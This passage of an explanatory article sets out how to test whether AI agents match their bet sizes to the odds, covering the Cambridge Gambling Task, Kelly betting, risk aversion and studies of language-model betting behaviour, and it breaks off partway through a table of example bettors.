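# Measuring whether AI agents match their risk-taking to the odds

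## What it means to match risk to the odds

An agent acting on incomplete information has to judge what is likely and decide how much to risk on that judgment. Psychologists study how people make the second decision by having them gamble for points or small sums of money. Researchers now give similar tests to AI agents, which are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) that choose actions as well as produce answers, often using tools such as web search or a command line. These tests measure whether an agent risks more when the probabilities and payoffs favour it and less when they do not.

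In a simple game, ten boxes stand in a row, some red and the rest blue, and one of them holds a token. The agent sees the colours, guesses which colour hides the token, and stakes some of its points on the guess. It wins as many points as it staked if it is right and loses them if it is wrong. Suppose two agents play equally often at four ratios of boxes, 6:4, 7:3, 8:2 and 9:1. Both always guess the colour with more boxes, so in the long run both are right three times out of four. One stakes 90% of its points every time. The other stakes more as the odds improve: 25% at 6:4, 45% at 7:3, 65% at 8:2 and 85% at 9:1.

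Counting correct guesses does not distinguish these two agents. But at 6:4 the guess fails four times in ten. When it does, the flat bettor drops from 100 points to 10, while the other agent still has 75.

Something close to the flat bettor exists. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models and 120 people a version of this game, the Cambridge Gambling Task. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% at every ratio. The people staked about a quarter of their points at 6:4 and raised their bets as the odds improved, although they backed the majority colour less reliably than the models did. (All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures illustrate a pattern better than they describe current systems.)

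Whether flat staking is a mistake depends on what the agent is supposed to achieve. To get the highest average score in that game, a player should stake the maximum, 95%, at every ratio, as Li and colleagues note, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did earn the highest totals of any model. If the goal is instead for points to grow over many rounds, there is reason to prefer the growth-optimal bet, a proportion that rises with the odds. By that standard, 90% at 6:4 is far too much.

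### Three abilities in one bet

To bet well, an agent must estimate a probability, choose the better side, and decide how much to risk. It can do any of these well while doing another badly. Estimating the probability is very easy in the box game, where the agent only has to count boxes, but it takes most of the effort in a bet on a football match.

Choosing the better side of a bet takes more than estimating the probability, because the better side also depends on what each side pays. Suppose an outcome has a 25% chance and pays five points for every point staked. The bet gains an average of 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.5 points per point staked, so backing the unlikely outcome is sensible. The better side is always the likelier one only when both sides pay the same, as with the boxes.

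The 2026 football World Cup provided a natural experiment for separating these abilities. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI agents (Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok) search the web before each of the 104 matches, state probabilities, and place a virtual bet of up to $100. The four agents named the same most likely result in 92% of matches, but their returns on the money staked ranged from −18% for Claude to +10% for Grok.

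Some of that spread comes from the choice of side. Claude agreed with the others about who would probably win, but placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite, compared with 5% for Grok. The agents also sized their bets differently. Grok's stakes rose with its confidence in the result it backed (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is the maximum), while Claude's fell slightly as its confidence rose (−0.20). Gemini's stakes also rose with its confidence, though less closely (0.54), and they were large throughout the tournament, averaging $84 out of a possible $100. A negative correlation like Claude's can be reasonable, because long odds can justify a larger bet on a less likely result. Claude's bets lost money, but it made only 73 of them, in a tournament where favourites won somewhat more often than their odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned more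 than any of the four agents did. The returns are therefore weak evidence about which agent bets best, though they are better evidence that agents with nearly the same forecasts can bet very differently.

### The terms, on one example

Let the boxes be seven red and three blue, and let an agent with 100 points put 50 of them on red.

The *probability* of red is 0.7. On the simplest frequency view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a probability is the share of cases in which an event happens, so the token lies under red in 700 rounds out of 1,000. The *odds* express the same fact as a ratio of the chances for and against, 7:3. The *payoff* is the number of points gained or lost with each outcome, here +50 or −50. The *stake* is what the agent puts at risk on the decision, here 50 points, and the *bet proportion* is that stake as a share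 of the points it holds, here 50%.

*Expected value* is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = +20 points. *Variance* measures how widely the results scatter around that average. The two outcomes are 30 points above it and 70 points below it, so the variance is 0.7 × 30² + 0.3 × 70² = 2,100. If the agent had staked 5 points instead of 50, the expected value would be +2 and the variance 21. Multiplying the stake by ten multiplies the average gain by ten and the variance by a hundred, so an agent that has chosen the right side still has to judge how much to bet.

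*Risk attitude* is an agent's general willingness to accept variance. Given a choice between 20 points for certain and the bet above, which is worth 20 points on average, a risk-averse agent takes the points and a risk-seeking agent takes the bet. *Odds sensitivity* is how much an agent changes its stake, or its willingness to act at all, when the probabilities or payoffs change. An agent that stakes 40% at 7:3 and 80% at 9:1 changes its stake by 40 percentage points, while an agent that stakes 90% at both doesn't change its stake at all.

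*Probability calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated agent gives 100 claims a probability of 70%, about 70 of them should turn out true. This can only be checked over many forecasts, because a single event, such as a particular sports match, happens only once and has no frequency to compare with the forecast.

### Why a calibrated agent can still bet badly

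Calibration does not measure what the agent does with its probabilities or guarantee that they are useful. If 60% of a set of claims are true, an agent that assigns every claim a probability of 60% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell good bets from poor ones.

Suppose, though, that the probabilities are both calibrated and informative. The agent still has to combine them with the payoffs, and this step can fail by itself. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, work with decisions of the simplest kind, act or hold. Acting needlessly has one cost and failing to act when action was needed has another. Acting is the better choice once the probability that action is needed reaches

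action threshold = cost of needless action ÷ (cost of needless action + cost of failing to act).

One of their cases concerns a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is a risk of 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. Suppose an agent correctly puts the risk at 15%. Offering support then has an expected cost of 0.85 × 100 = 85, compared with 0.15 × 1,000 = 150 for holding back. An agent that holds back because 15% is unlikely has made the wrong decision despite estimating the risk correctly. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would rise to about 91%, and holding back would be right on the same evidence.

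Yamin and colleagues found that small language models often chose actions that did not follow from the probabilities they had just stated. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026) found a similar problem in larger models, which were free to decline to answer as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Their stated confidence stayed steady as the penalty grew, as it should, since a penalty does not change whether an answer is true. Models in the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash were also well calibrated on the easier question sets. But the models failed to abstain when the penalties made abstaining the better choice.

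*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It measured the confidence of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. The model abstained less often when it was more confident, even without instructions about when to abstain. So confidence does affect the decision, at least in that model. The two results are compatible, because an agent can abstain less when it is more confident and still use the wrong confidence threshold for the payoffs.

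The reverse failure also occurs. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of play under hidden information, points out that a model can act consistently with its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are badly wrong. Better rules for deciding how much to stake won't help such a model, because the error is in its probabilities.

### Why a cautious agent can still be insensitive

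An agent that stakes 10% of its points at every ratio is as insensitive to the odds as one that always stakes 90%. At 9:1, with 100 points in hand, it expects to gain 8 points, while staking 80% would give an expected gain of 64. Its losses are small because all its bets are small, and an evaluator who looks only at the average stake may mistake its caution for good judgement.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 100 people to rate the risk in a situation and then choose a more or less cautious action. The tasks were drone navigation, hospital triage and investment. They separate risk attitude from sensitivity to risk by plotting action against perceived risk. The height of the curve gives the attitude, and its slope gives the sensitivity. The ranking by attitude held across the three tasks for every model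 except Grok 4, which was the least cautious in drone navigation and the most cautious in the other two. The ranking by slope changed from task to task. Six models is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that adjusts well to risk in one setting will do so in another. The slope also depends on the risk the agent perceives, so an agent that misreads the risk can have a steep slope and still fail to match the real odds.

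Poker offers an example of caution with little adjustment. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) seated six copies of a model at a table, each starting with 1,000 chips, and raised the big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the minimum bet for entering a hand, from 10 chips to 200. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that entered the fewest hands, and its rate of entry hardly changed as the blind rose twentyfold. Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro started from similarly low rates and did cut back, which suggests that Gemini also had room to become more careful. Because the experiment varied the blind but not the chances of the cards, it provides evidence about how these models respond to payoffs but not to probabilities.

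An agent can also be both cautious and sensitive to the odds. In Li and colleagues' box game, Gemini 1.5 Pro placed the lowest bets of the five models, mostly under 30%, but still raised them noticeably when the odds were best.

### Known odds and hidden odds

With *known odds*, the agent is given the probabilities or can work them out directly, as when it can count the boxes. With *hidden odds*, it has to learn or estimate them, as in most decisions outside a laboratory. *Characterising a stress-sensitive default mode network (DMN) deficit in major psychiatric disorders* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cambridge Gambling Task as one in which the player knows the probabilities and does not have to find them by trial and error.

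A test that hides the odds is closer to real work than one that states them, but a small stake is harder to interpret. It might come from a lack of information about the probability, which can't happen when the odds are known. The agent might have estimated the probability poorly, or made a fair estimate from little evidence. Seven successes in ten tries suggest a probability of 70%, but a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. The agent might also dislike unknown probabilities themselves, a common tendency in people that economists call ambiguity aversion. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* tested people with gambles that either displayed the probability or covered it with a grey mask, and cites earlier findings that attitudes to the two kinds of gamble are separable.

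### Why evaluators use bets

A model that answers "yes" to a question may be nearly certain or may be guessing, and the reply looks the same either way. A bet adds an explicit penalty for being wrong, which a plain answer lacks, and the agent has to respond to that penalty.

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency on each prediction. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 units were right about 74% of the time. Only two of the 170 predictions with stakes of 40,000 or more were wrong. The size of the stakes evidently gave information that a yes or no would have left out, but these results don't show that the stakes were the right size for the odds.

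A single stake is still ambiguous. *Decision making in young people at familial risk of depression* notes that a bet in the Cambridge Gambling Task reflects both confidence in the choice and willingness to risk points already held. An agent that stakes 30% of its points may doubt its choice, or it may be confident but unwilling to risk more. To separate these explanations from a response to the odds, an evaluator can change the odds, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the stake changes.

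An evaluator must therefore first choose a standard, because staking 90% whatever the odds is nearly ideal for one aim and reckless for another. The next choice is the task. Known odds are enough to test how the agent sizes its bets, but the odds should be hidden if the test includes learning the probabilities. The evaluator then needs enough trials at each level of the odds to distinguish a response from noise. If the stakes don't follow the odds, the evaluator has to find out whether the agent misjudged the probability, chose the wrong side or set the wrong stake. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by fixing the payoffs and using tasks with known correct probabilities, which leaves fewer possible sources of error. The last step is to extend the test to actions with real consequences, such as making a purchase or deleting a file,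 where the evaluator must also work out the probabilities and losses that the box game provides.

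## Deciding what the right bet would be

Suppose an agent with 100 points stakes 50 of them on red when seven of the ten boxes are red. If the goal is the highest average score, it should have staked more. If the goal is the fastest long-run growth in points over many rounds, 50 is slightly too many. For a moderately risk-averse player, 50 is more than double the right amount. The evaluator therefore has to choose the objective before scoring the bet.

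### Expected value

Let p be the probability of winning and r the net odds, meaning the profit on each point staked (r is 1 for the boxes, which pay even money). If an agent stakes a proportion f of its points, it multiplies them on average by

1 + f × (rp − (1 − p)).

The part in brackets is the *edge*, the average profit per point staked. When the edge is positive, the average score rises linearly with f, so the best stake is the largest one the rules allow. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) notes that this holds even when the chance of winning an even-money bet is only slightly above one half. In the box game, 95% therefore gives the best average score at every ratio. An agent that perfectly maximises expected value shows no odds sensitivity in its stakes, although it still has to switch sides when the majority colour changes.

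### The growth-optimal bet

A high average can go together with a bankroll that nearly always shrinks. To see how, follow one bankroll through many rounds. A win multiplies it by 1 + rf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so after n rounds with m wins the agent holds its starting amount times

(1 + rf)ᵐ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Over many rounds the share of wins, m/n, settles near p. This is the law of large numbers, the starting point of the derivation in *Optimal Betting* (2025). The long-run growth rate per round is then

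g(f) = p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The curve rises, peaks and falls. At the peak its slope is zero, which means that pr/(1 + rf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Multiplying out and solving for f gives

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r.

The Kelly formula, published by John Kelly in 1956, sets the growth-optimal bet, as a fraction of the bankroll, at the edge divided by the odds. If the edge is zero or negative, the best stake is nothing. A 25% chance at five to one has an edge of 0.5, so the growth-optimal bet is 10%. An even-money bet with a 75% chance has the same edge but a growth-optimal bet of 50%, because it loses much less often.

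At even money the formula reduces to 2p − 1, as *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) notes. For the boxes, that gives bets of 20% at 6:4, 40% at 7:3, 60% at 8:2 and 80% at 9:1.

The two standards give different results for a 95% stake at 6:4. Averaged over everyone who might make the bet, it multiplies points by 0.6 × 1.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 1.19 per round. The expected change in log wealth is 0.6 ln 1.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05, or about −0.80, which means a typical player's points shrink as if multiplied by 0.45 each round.

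If 1,000 players start with 100 points each and stake 95% of their points in each of ten rounds, their average rises to about 570 points. But a player with six wins and four losses, the expected number of each, ends with 0.03 points, and only about 46 of the 1,000 finish ahead. About six players win all ten rounds and end with roughly 79,500 points each, which together make up 84% of all the points. With more rounds, the average keeps rising by 19% a round, while the share of players who are ahead falls towards zero. Players who stake 20% average only about 148 points after ten rounds, but a player with six wins and four losses ends with 122.

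The Cambridge Gambling Task offers the player only five stakes: 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. At 7:3 they compare as follows.

| Stake | Average multiplier per round | Expected change in log wealth | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | +0.019 | +1.9% |
| 25% | 1.10 | +0.070 | +7.2% |
| 50% | 1.20 | +0.076 | +7.9% |
| 75% | 1.30 | −0.024 | −2.4% |
| 95% | 1.38 | −0.431 | −35.0% |

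At 7:3, the stake on this menu that maximizes growth is 50%, though 25% is nearly as good and 75% is much worse. Because 25% and 75% are equally far from 50%, an evaluator should score a bet by how much growth it gives up rather than by its distance from the best stake. The same calculation gives 25% at 6:4, 50% at 8:2 and 75% at 9:1. Since the best stake is the same at 7:3 and 8:2, an agent that bets the same amount at both ratios has not shown that it is insensitive to the odds.

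### Choosing a degree of risk aversion

Both standards are special cases of maximising average utility, where a *utility function* assigns a value to each level of wealth. If utility rises in proportion to wealth, the agent is risk-neutral and maximises expected value. If each extra point is worth less than the one before, the agent is risk-averse, because a loss lowers its utility by more than an equal gain raises it.

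Economists often use the family of utility functions w^(1 − a)/(1 − a), where w is wealth and a is the degree of risk aversion. Setting a to 0 gives risk neutrality. As a approaches 1, maximising this utility becomes the same as maximising log wealth, the Kelly standard. Setting a to 2 gives −1/w, which leads to smaller stakes than the Kelly standard. For even-money bets, the best fraction of wealth to stake is (s − 1)/(s + 1), where s is p/(1 − p) raised to the power 1/a and p is the probability of winning.

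| Boxes | Expected value (a = 0) | Growth (a = 1) | More cautious (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:4 | 95% | 20% (25%) | 10% (5%) |
| 7:3 | 95% | 40% (50%) | 21% (25%) |
| 8:2 | 95% | 60% (50%) | 33% (25%) |
| 9:1 | 95% | 80% (75%) | 50% (50%) |

The figures in brackets are the best choices from the five-stake menu.

Risk aversion can also take a form that this family does not capture. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory gives extra weight to worse outcomes instead of changing their utilities. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives a medical example. One treatment costs the patient two years of life for certain, and the other has a 10% chance of costing 18. The second has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years. But suppose the patient squares the 90% chance of escaping the loss, which reduces it to 81%. The loss then gets the remaining 19% of the weight, so the second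 treatment counts as a loss of 0.19 × 18 = 3.4 years, and the first is better.

Under the same squaring, a player facing the boxes should stake the minimum at 6:4 and 7:3 and the maximum at 8:2 and 9:1, because p² passes one half when p is about 0.71. So two risk-averse agents can place very different bets without either making a mistake.

### When the probability may be wrong

The Kelly formula treats p as known. If the agent overestimates p, it bets too much and can lose heavily. Suppose the true chance is 60% but the agent believes it is 80%. It then stakes 60% of its bankroll, which typically shrinks by about 8% a round. If it staked 30%, half of what the formula prescribes, its bankroll would typically grow by about 1.5% a round.

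Staking a fixed share of the Kelly bet is called *fractional Kelly*. It reduces growth fairly little when the agent's probability is right. At a true 60%, halving the stake from 20% to 10% lowers the growth rate by a quarter. Professional gamblers have used it for this reason. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents bet on a football season, describes how Bill Benter adopted fractional stakes in Hong Kong horse racing to make his bets less sensitive to errors in his estimates.

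However, cutting every bet does not always help. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) writes the chance of winning as 0.5 + δ and shows that, for small edges, staking a proportion b gives a growth rate of about 2bδ − b²/2. The rate peaks at b = 2δ and falls to zero at b = 4δ. It falls equally fast on either side, so underestimating the edge reduces growth as much as overestimating it by the same amount. In the paper's preliminary work, it was hard to beat ordinary Kelly stakes by allowing for the typical accuracy of the estimates. The case for cutting is stronger when most errors are overestimates. That is likely for an agent that searches for attractive bets, because it will tend to pick the ones whose chances it has overestimated.

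Smaller stakes also cannot make a bet on the wrong outcome profitable. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with three possible outcomes whose true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market puts them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster puts them at 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster is closer to the truth than the market when measured by squared error, yet it would lose an average of 28% of its bankroll with Kelly staking and 14% with half Kelly. Squared error is the wrong measure here because growth under Kelly staking depends on a logarithmic comparison of the forecast with the market, as Grady and colleagues show. By that comparison, this forecaster is worse than the market.

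None of this gives an agent a reason to bet less in the box game, where it can count the boxes. If it stakes half the Kelly bet there, it must be risk-averse or making an error.

### Actions that cannot be scaled

An agent can stake 20% of its points, but it can't send 20% of an email. For all-or-nothing actions, let success gain 1 and failure lose L, and let declining leave things as they are. The agent should act when

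p > L/(1 + L).

This is the action threshold from the previous section, with L as the loss from acting needlessly and the forgone gain of 1 as the loss from holding back.

| Loss L for a gain of 1 | Threshold, expected value | Threshold, growth with a bankroll of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| 100 | 99.0% | never act unless certain |

At L = 100, an agent that succeeds 98% of the time should decline, because its average payoff from acting is 0.98 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02. The thresholds for large losses are close together near 100%, so an agent facing such losses has to distinguish 98% from 99.5%, which is much harder than distinguishing 60% from 80%.

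The last column maximises expected log wealth instead. The choice of standard hardly matters for small losses, but it matters a great deal when failure would take the whole bankroll. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under the log standard no finite gain can make up for any chance of ruin. Few people would follow that rule in every case. For example, they drive to the shops although driving carries a small risk of death.

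### Samuelson's objection to the Kelly standard

*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) states the central result for repeated betting: if one player uses Kelly bets, which are growth-optimal, and another uses a fixed strategy that is not Kelly-optimal, the ratio of the first player's wealth to the second's goes to infinity with probability one. This seems to give the Kelly bet a special status, but it may not follow that any rational agent with enough rounds ahead should bet this way.

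The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that this does not follow. In *The backward art of investing money*, he holds that only people whose utility is the logarithm of wealth should maximise long-run growth. The box game shows why. Take the more cautious player above, with utility −1/w, who wants the average of 1/w to be as low as possible. Kelly staking at even money multiplies wealth by 2p after a win and by 2(1 − p) after a loss. The average of one over the multiplier is therefore

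p/(2p) + (1 − p)/(2(1 − p)) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

So this player is no better off with Kelly bets than with no bets at all, however many rounds it plays. At 6:4 it does best with a smaller stake of about 10%. For a risk-neutral player, Kelly bets are too small, because the maximum stake gives a higher average over any number of rounds.

A near-certainty of coming out ahead isn't enough to make a series of bets worth taking, because the worst losses grow larger as they become less likely. Samuelson made this point in an earlier essay on the fallacy of large numbers, *Risk and Uncertainty*. Someone who takes the same bet a hundred times, risking $100 each time, could lose $10,000. The chance of that may be as low as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but a person living at bare subsistence might still refuse the series.

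*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) is the fullest reply, and Ziemba begins it by conceding the theory. In Ziemba's own simulation, players started with a wealth of 1,000 and made 700 bets in a row, each with a 14% edge. Over 1,000 runs, median final wealth was 17,269 with full Kelly and 8,043 with half Kelly. Starting wealth grew a hundredfold in 166 runs with full Kelly, compared with one run with half Kelly. But full Kelly failed to finish ahead in 130 runs, compared with 46 for half Kelly, and its worst run turned 1,000 into 18.

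Ziemba defends Kelly betting as very useful for people who want growth and can tolerate swings in their wealth along the way. He also cites the economist Harry Markowitz, who says that a strategy that eventually moves ahead and stays ahead forever does better "in the long run" in the ordinary sense of the words. Markowitz adds that an investor with a finite life need not adopt it.

*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run can take very many plays to reach when investments are risky, though a moderate number can be enough when risk is low. At 6:4, a full-Kelly player needs roughly 1,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a half-Kelly player, compared with about 30 at 9:1. A test of a few dozen rounds at 6:4 is therefore too short to judge which of the two bet better using the theorem.

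Samuelson is right that growth is one goal among several, so an evaluator can't call every departure from the Kelly bet irrational. But the reply shows that the Kelly bet is a sound benchmark for an agent whose task is to grow one bankroll.

### Whose attitude to risk

Agents usually take risks with other people's money, time or data, which also raises the question of whose attitude to risk they should have. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) shows why this matters with two bets on a fair coin, one that wins 10 or loses 1 and another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent between them, but almost any user would have a preference.

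The best argument for risk neutrality is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, distinguishes between an agent that acts for its individual user and one that acts for a designer or regulator who controls many agents. Across the very large number of choices a designer is responsible for, the total will almost certainly be better if every agent maximises expected value than if every agent is cautious. This argument works best when the outcomes are independent and add up. Copies of one model may share a mistaken belief and all fail together, and then the losses won't average out. Samuelson's warning about rare, very large losses also applies.

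Growth-seeking suits an agent that manages a single fund over a long period. The fund's gains and losses multiply, so the average across many users can be high even when the typical user's fund collapses. Too much caution is also a mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a saver who always picks the safe option will very likely retire with far less, even though each choice felt comfortable. Samuelson's objection to growth-seeking is that a user may reasonably prefer more safety than the growth-optimal bet provides.

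The third position is that the agent should be risk-averse, either because its user is or because it doesn't know the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral, so an assistant meant to represent its user would misrepresent most users by being risk-neutral. Buchak (2017) defends a strongly cautious default in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* for cases where the person's attitude is unknown. Nebel argues against her use of this default in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism* and describes it as the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

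Even supporters of caution disagree about how to choose for a user whose attitude to risk is known. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Buchak thinks we must defer to that person, while the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks we may reasonably choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves. The answer depends largely on whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who gambles a cautious client's savings and happens to win. The client has lost nothing if she cares only about money, but she has lost something despite the profit if she also cares about not having her savings put at risk.

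The arguments apply to different situations more than they contradict one another. Risk neutrality is easiest to defend for many small, independent decisions, such as choosing the order in which to retry failed downloads. It is hard to defend when one person bears all of a large loss from a risk they would have refused.

Current models differ on what the right bet is. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50:50 gamble worth ten tokens on average. They recorded the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the sure tokens. A risk-neutral model would switch at about 9.5, because the offers moved in one-token steps. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a person. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 for itself and 8.0 for a person, and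 Kimi K3 at 9.6 and 7.8. Five of the nine models treated beneficiaries differently, and each of the five was at least as cautious for a person as for any other beneficiary. The study does not separate dislike of risk from a belief that extra tokens are worth less, and all its gambles had even odds. It still shows that an evaluator can't assume which standard a model will adopt when the prompt doesn't specify one.

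### Stating the objective in the prompt

A betting test should therefore tell the agent what to maximise, how many rounds remain, and whether winnings carry over. If every round starts afresh with 100 points and the goal is the highest total over many rounds, the agent should stake the maximum each time, because the results of the rounds are added together. The Kelly bets are right if points carry over and the goal is the highest expected logarithm of final points.

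Even when points carry over between rounds, the right bet depends on the agent's goal. An agent asked only to "finish with as many points as possible" could reasonably stake 95% of its points at 6:4 to raise its average result, or 20% to raise its typical result. The number of rounds matters most when there is a target. An agent that has 100 points, needs 150 to pass and has one round left should stake at least 50, even at 6:4.

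The wording of a test can change an agent's behaviour considerably. In some of the realistic scenarios that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, including one on agricultural policy, most of the variation in the models' choices came from adding a sentence that told them to maximise a particular quantity. With such a sentence, the test measures how well the agent pursues a given goal rather than what it does by default.

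To measure an agent's default behavior, an evaluator should leave the objective unstated and compare the agent's stakes with several standards. On the five-stake menu, staking 95% at every ratio fits maximizing expected value. Stakes of 25%, 50%, 50% and 75% fit maximizing growth, and 5%, 25%, 25% and 50% fit the more cautious utility function. Some patterns fit none of the standards described here, such as staking 50% at every ratio, or staking less as the odds improve while the payoffs stay the same. The evaluator can count these patterns as errors without first deciding which objective is correct.

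## The Cambridge Gambling Task and its scores

The ten-box game in the previous sections is a simplified version of the Cambridge Gambling Task. Rogers, Everitt and colleagues introduced the task in 1999, in *Dissociable deficits in the decision-making cognition of chronic amphetamine abusers*. They wanted to know whether long-term amphetamine users make the same kinds of poor decisions as people with damage to the orbital prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. Their task showed players the odds on the screen. In an earlier test, players drew from decks of cards whose payoffs they had to discover, so a player who chose badly might not have learned the odds yet.

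### A round of the task

The computer hides a yellow token at random in one of the ten red and blue boxes, and the player chooses a colour. Bets then appear one at a time, each for five seconds, and the player touches the one they want. The five bets are 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of the player's current points. If the player doesn't touch any of them, the computer places the last one. A box then opens to reveal the token, and the computer adds the bet to the player's points or subtracts it.

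In half of the task the bets start small and grow (the ascending order), and in the other half they start large and shrink (the descending order). Each half has four sequences of nine rounds, for a total of 72 rounds. Every sequence starts with 100 points and ends early if the player's score falls to one point, so a player who bets 95% and loses twice in a row has to wait for the next sequence.

Rogers and colleagues told players to treat the points as valuable and to collect as many as possible, but the points were worth no money. These instructions leave the player's objective open. Points multiply from round to round within a sequence, but the totals of separate sequences add up. The usual reading of the task treats bets that rise with the odds as good, which assumes that the player wants steady growth rather than the highest average total.

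### What the design separates

*Decision-making under risk* (2017), an article by the test's publisher, Cambridge Cognition, points out that information from one round doesn't help in the next, so the task requires little learning or memory.

The player also chooses a colour before choosing a bet, so the evaluator can see whether someone who recognises the likelier colour also bets a sensible amount on it. Because the bets are percentages of current points, a player who has lost most of their points is offered the same five proportions as one who is far ahead. Rogers and colleagues never told the players that the bets were percentages, and the players saw only amounts of points.

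Comparing bets across the two orders separates impatience from a taste for risk. An impatient player who always takes the second bet offered will stake 25% in the ascending order and 75% in the descending order. A patient player who wants to stake 75% will wait for that bet in the ascending order and take it early in the descending order, so the average stake will be the same in both. Rogers and colleagues treated a small difference between the orders as a sign of risk seeking, but that is only right if the bets are large, because a patient player who always stakes 25% shows no difference either.

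The order in which bets are offered has a large effect on how much people bet. Across the drug users and healthy volunteers in the 1999 study, the average bet was 54% in the ascending order and 72% in the descending order. A test that used only one order would have misjudged their general willingness to bet by about nine percentage points. A language model that reads all the possible bets at once doesn't have to wait for a larger or smaller one, but an evaluator can still reverse the list to check whether the order affects the model's bet.

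### The six scores

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Decision quality | Share of rounds in which the player backs the colour with more boxes |
| Overall bet proportion | Average stake, as a share of current points, over all rounds |
| Risk taking | The same average, but only over rounds in which the player backs the majority colour |
| Delay aversion | Average bet in the descending order minus average bet in the ascending order |
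| Deliberation time | Average time the player takes to choose a colour |
| Risk adjustment | How much the player's bets rise as the odds improve, relative to the average bet |

The risk-taking score is calculated without the rounds in which the player picks the minority colour, because the odds are then against the player. Someone who picks blue when nine of the ten boxes are red has a 10% chance of winning, so a large bet is not a response to good odds. Rogers and colleagues excluded the same rounds when they studied how bets changed with the ratio of red to blue boxes.

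Researchers do not use these names consistently. *Event-related brain response to visual cues in individuals with Internet gaming disorder* defines risk taking as in the table. But *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses "risk-taking index" for the average over all rounds and "rational adventure index" for the average over majority-colour rounds. *Changes in Loss Sensitivity During Treatment in Concurrent Disorders Inpatients* (Todesco, Chao and colleagues, 2022) measures deliberation time up to the bet, which includes any time spent waiting for the right bet to appear. Comparing results across studies therefore requires checking how each one defines its scores.

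A study of school bullying shows that groups can differ on some of these scores but not others. In *Understanding Risk-taking Behavior in Bullies, Victims, and Bully Victims*, 51 adolescents who were neither bullies nor victims had an average decision quality of 88%, risk taking of 53% and delay aversion of 26 percentage points. The 20 victims of bullying had nearly the same risk taking, at 52%, but higher decision quality, at 93%, and higher delay aversion, at 46 points.

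### Four bettors

Risk adjustment is the task's own measure of odds sensitivity. Yang and colleagues give the formula as

risk adjustment = (2B₉ + B₈ − B₇ − 2B₆) ÷ M,

where B₉ is the player's average bet proportion when the boxes are 9:1, B₈ is the average at 8:2 and so on, and M is the mean bet. The top line subtracts the bets at poor odds from the bets at good odds and gives double weight to the extremes. Dividing by the mean bet makes the result relative to how much the player usually stakes. A score of zero means that the bets don't rise with the odds overall, and a negative score means that the player bets more when the odds are worse.

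Here are four bettors who always back the majority colour.

| Bettor | 6:4 | 7:3 | 8:2 | 9:1 | Mean bet | Risk adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Growth-optimal | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 2.8 |
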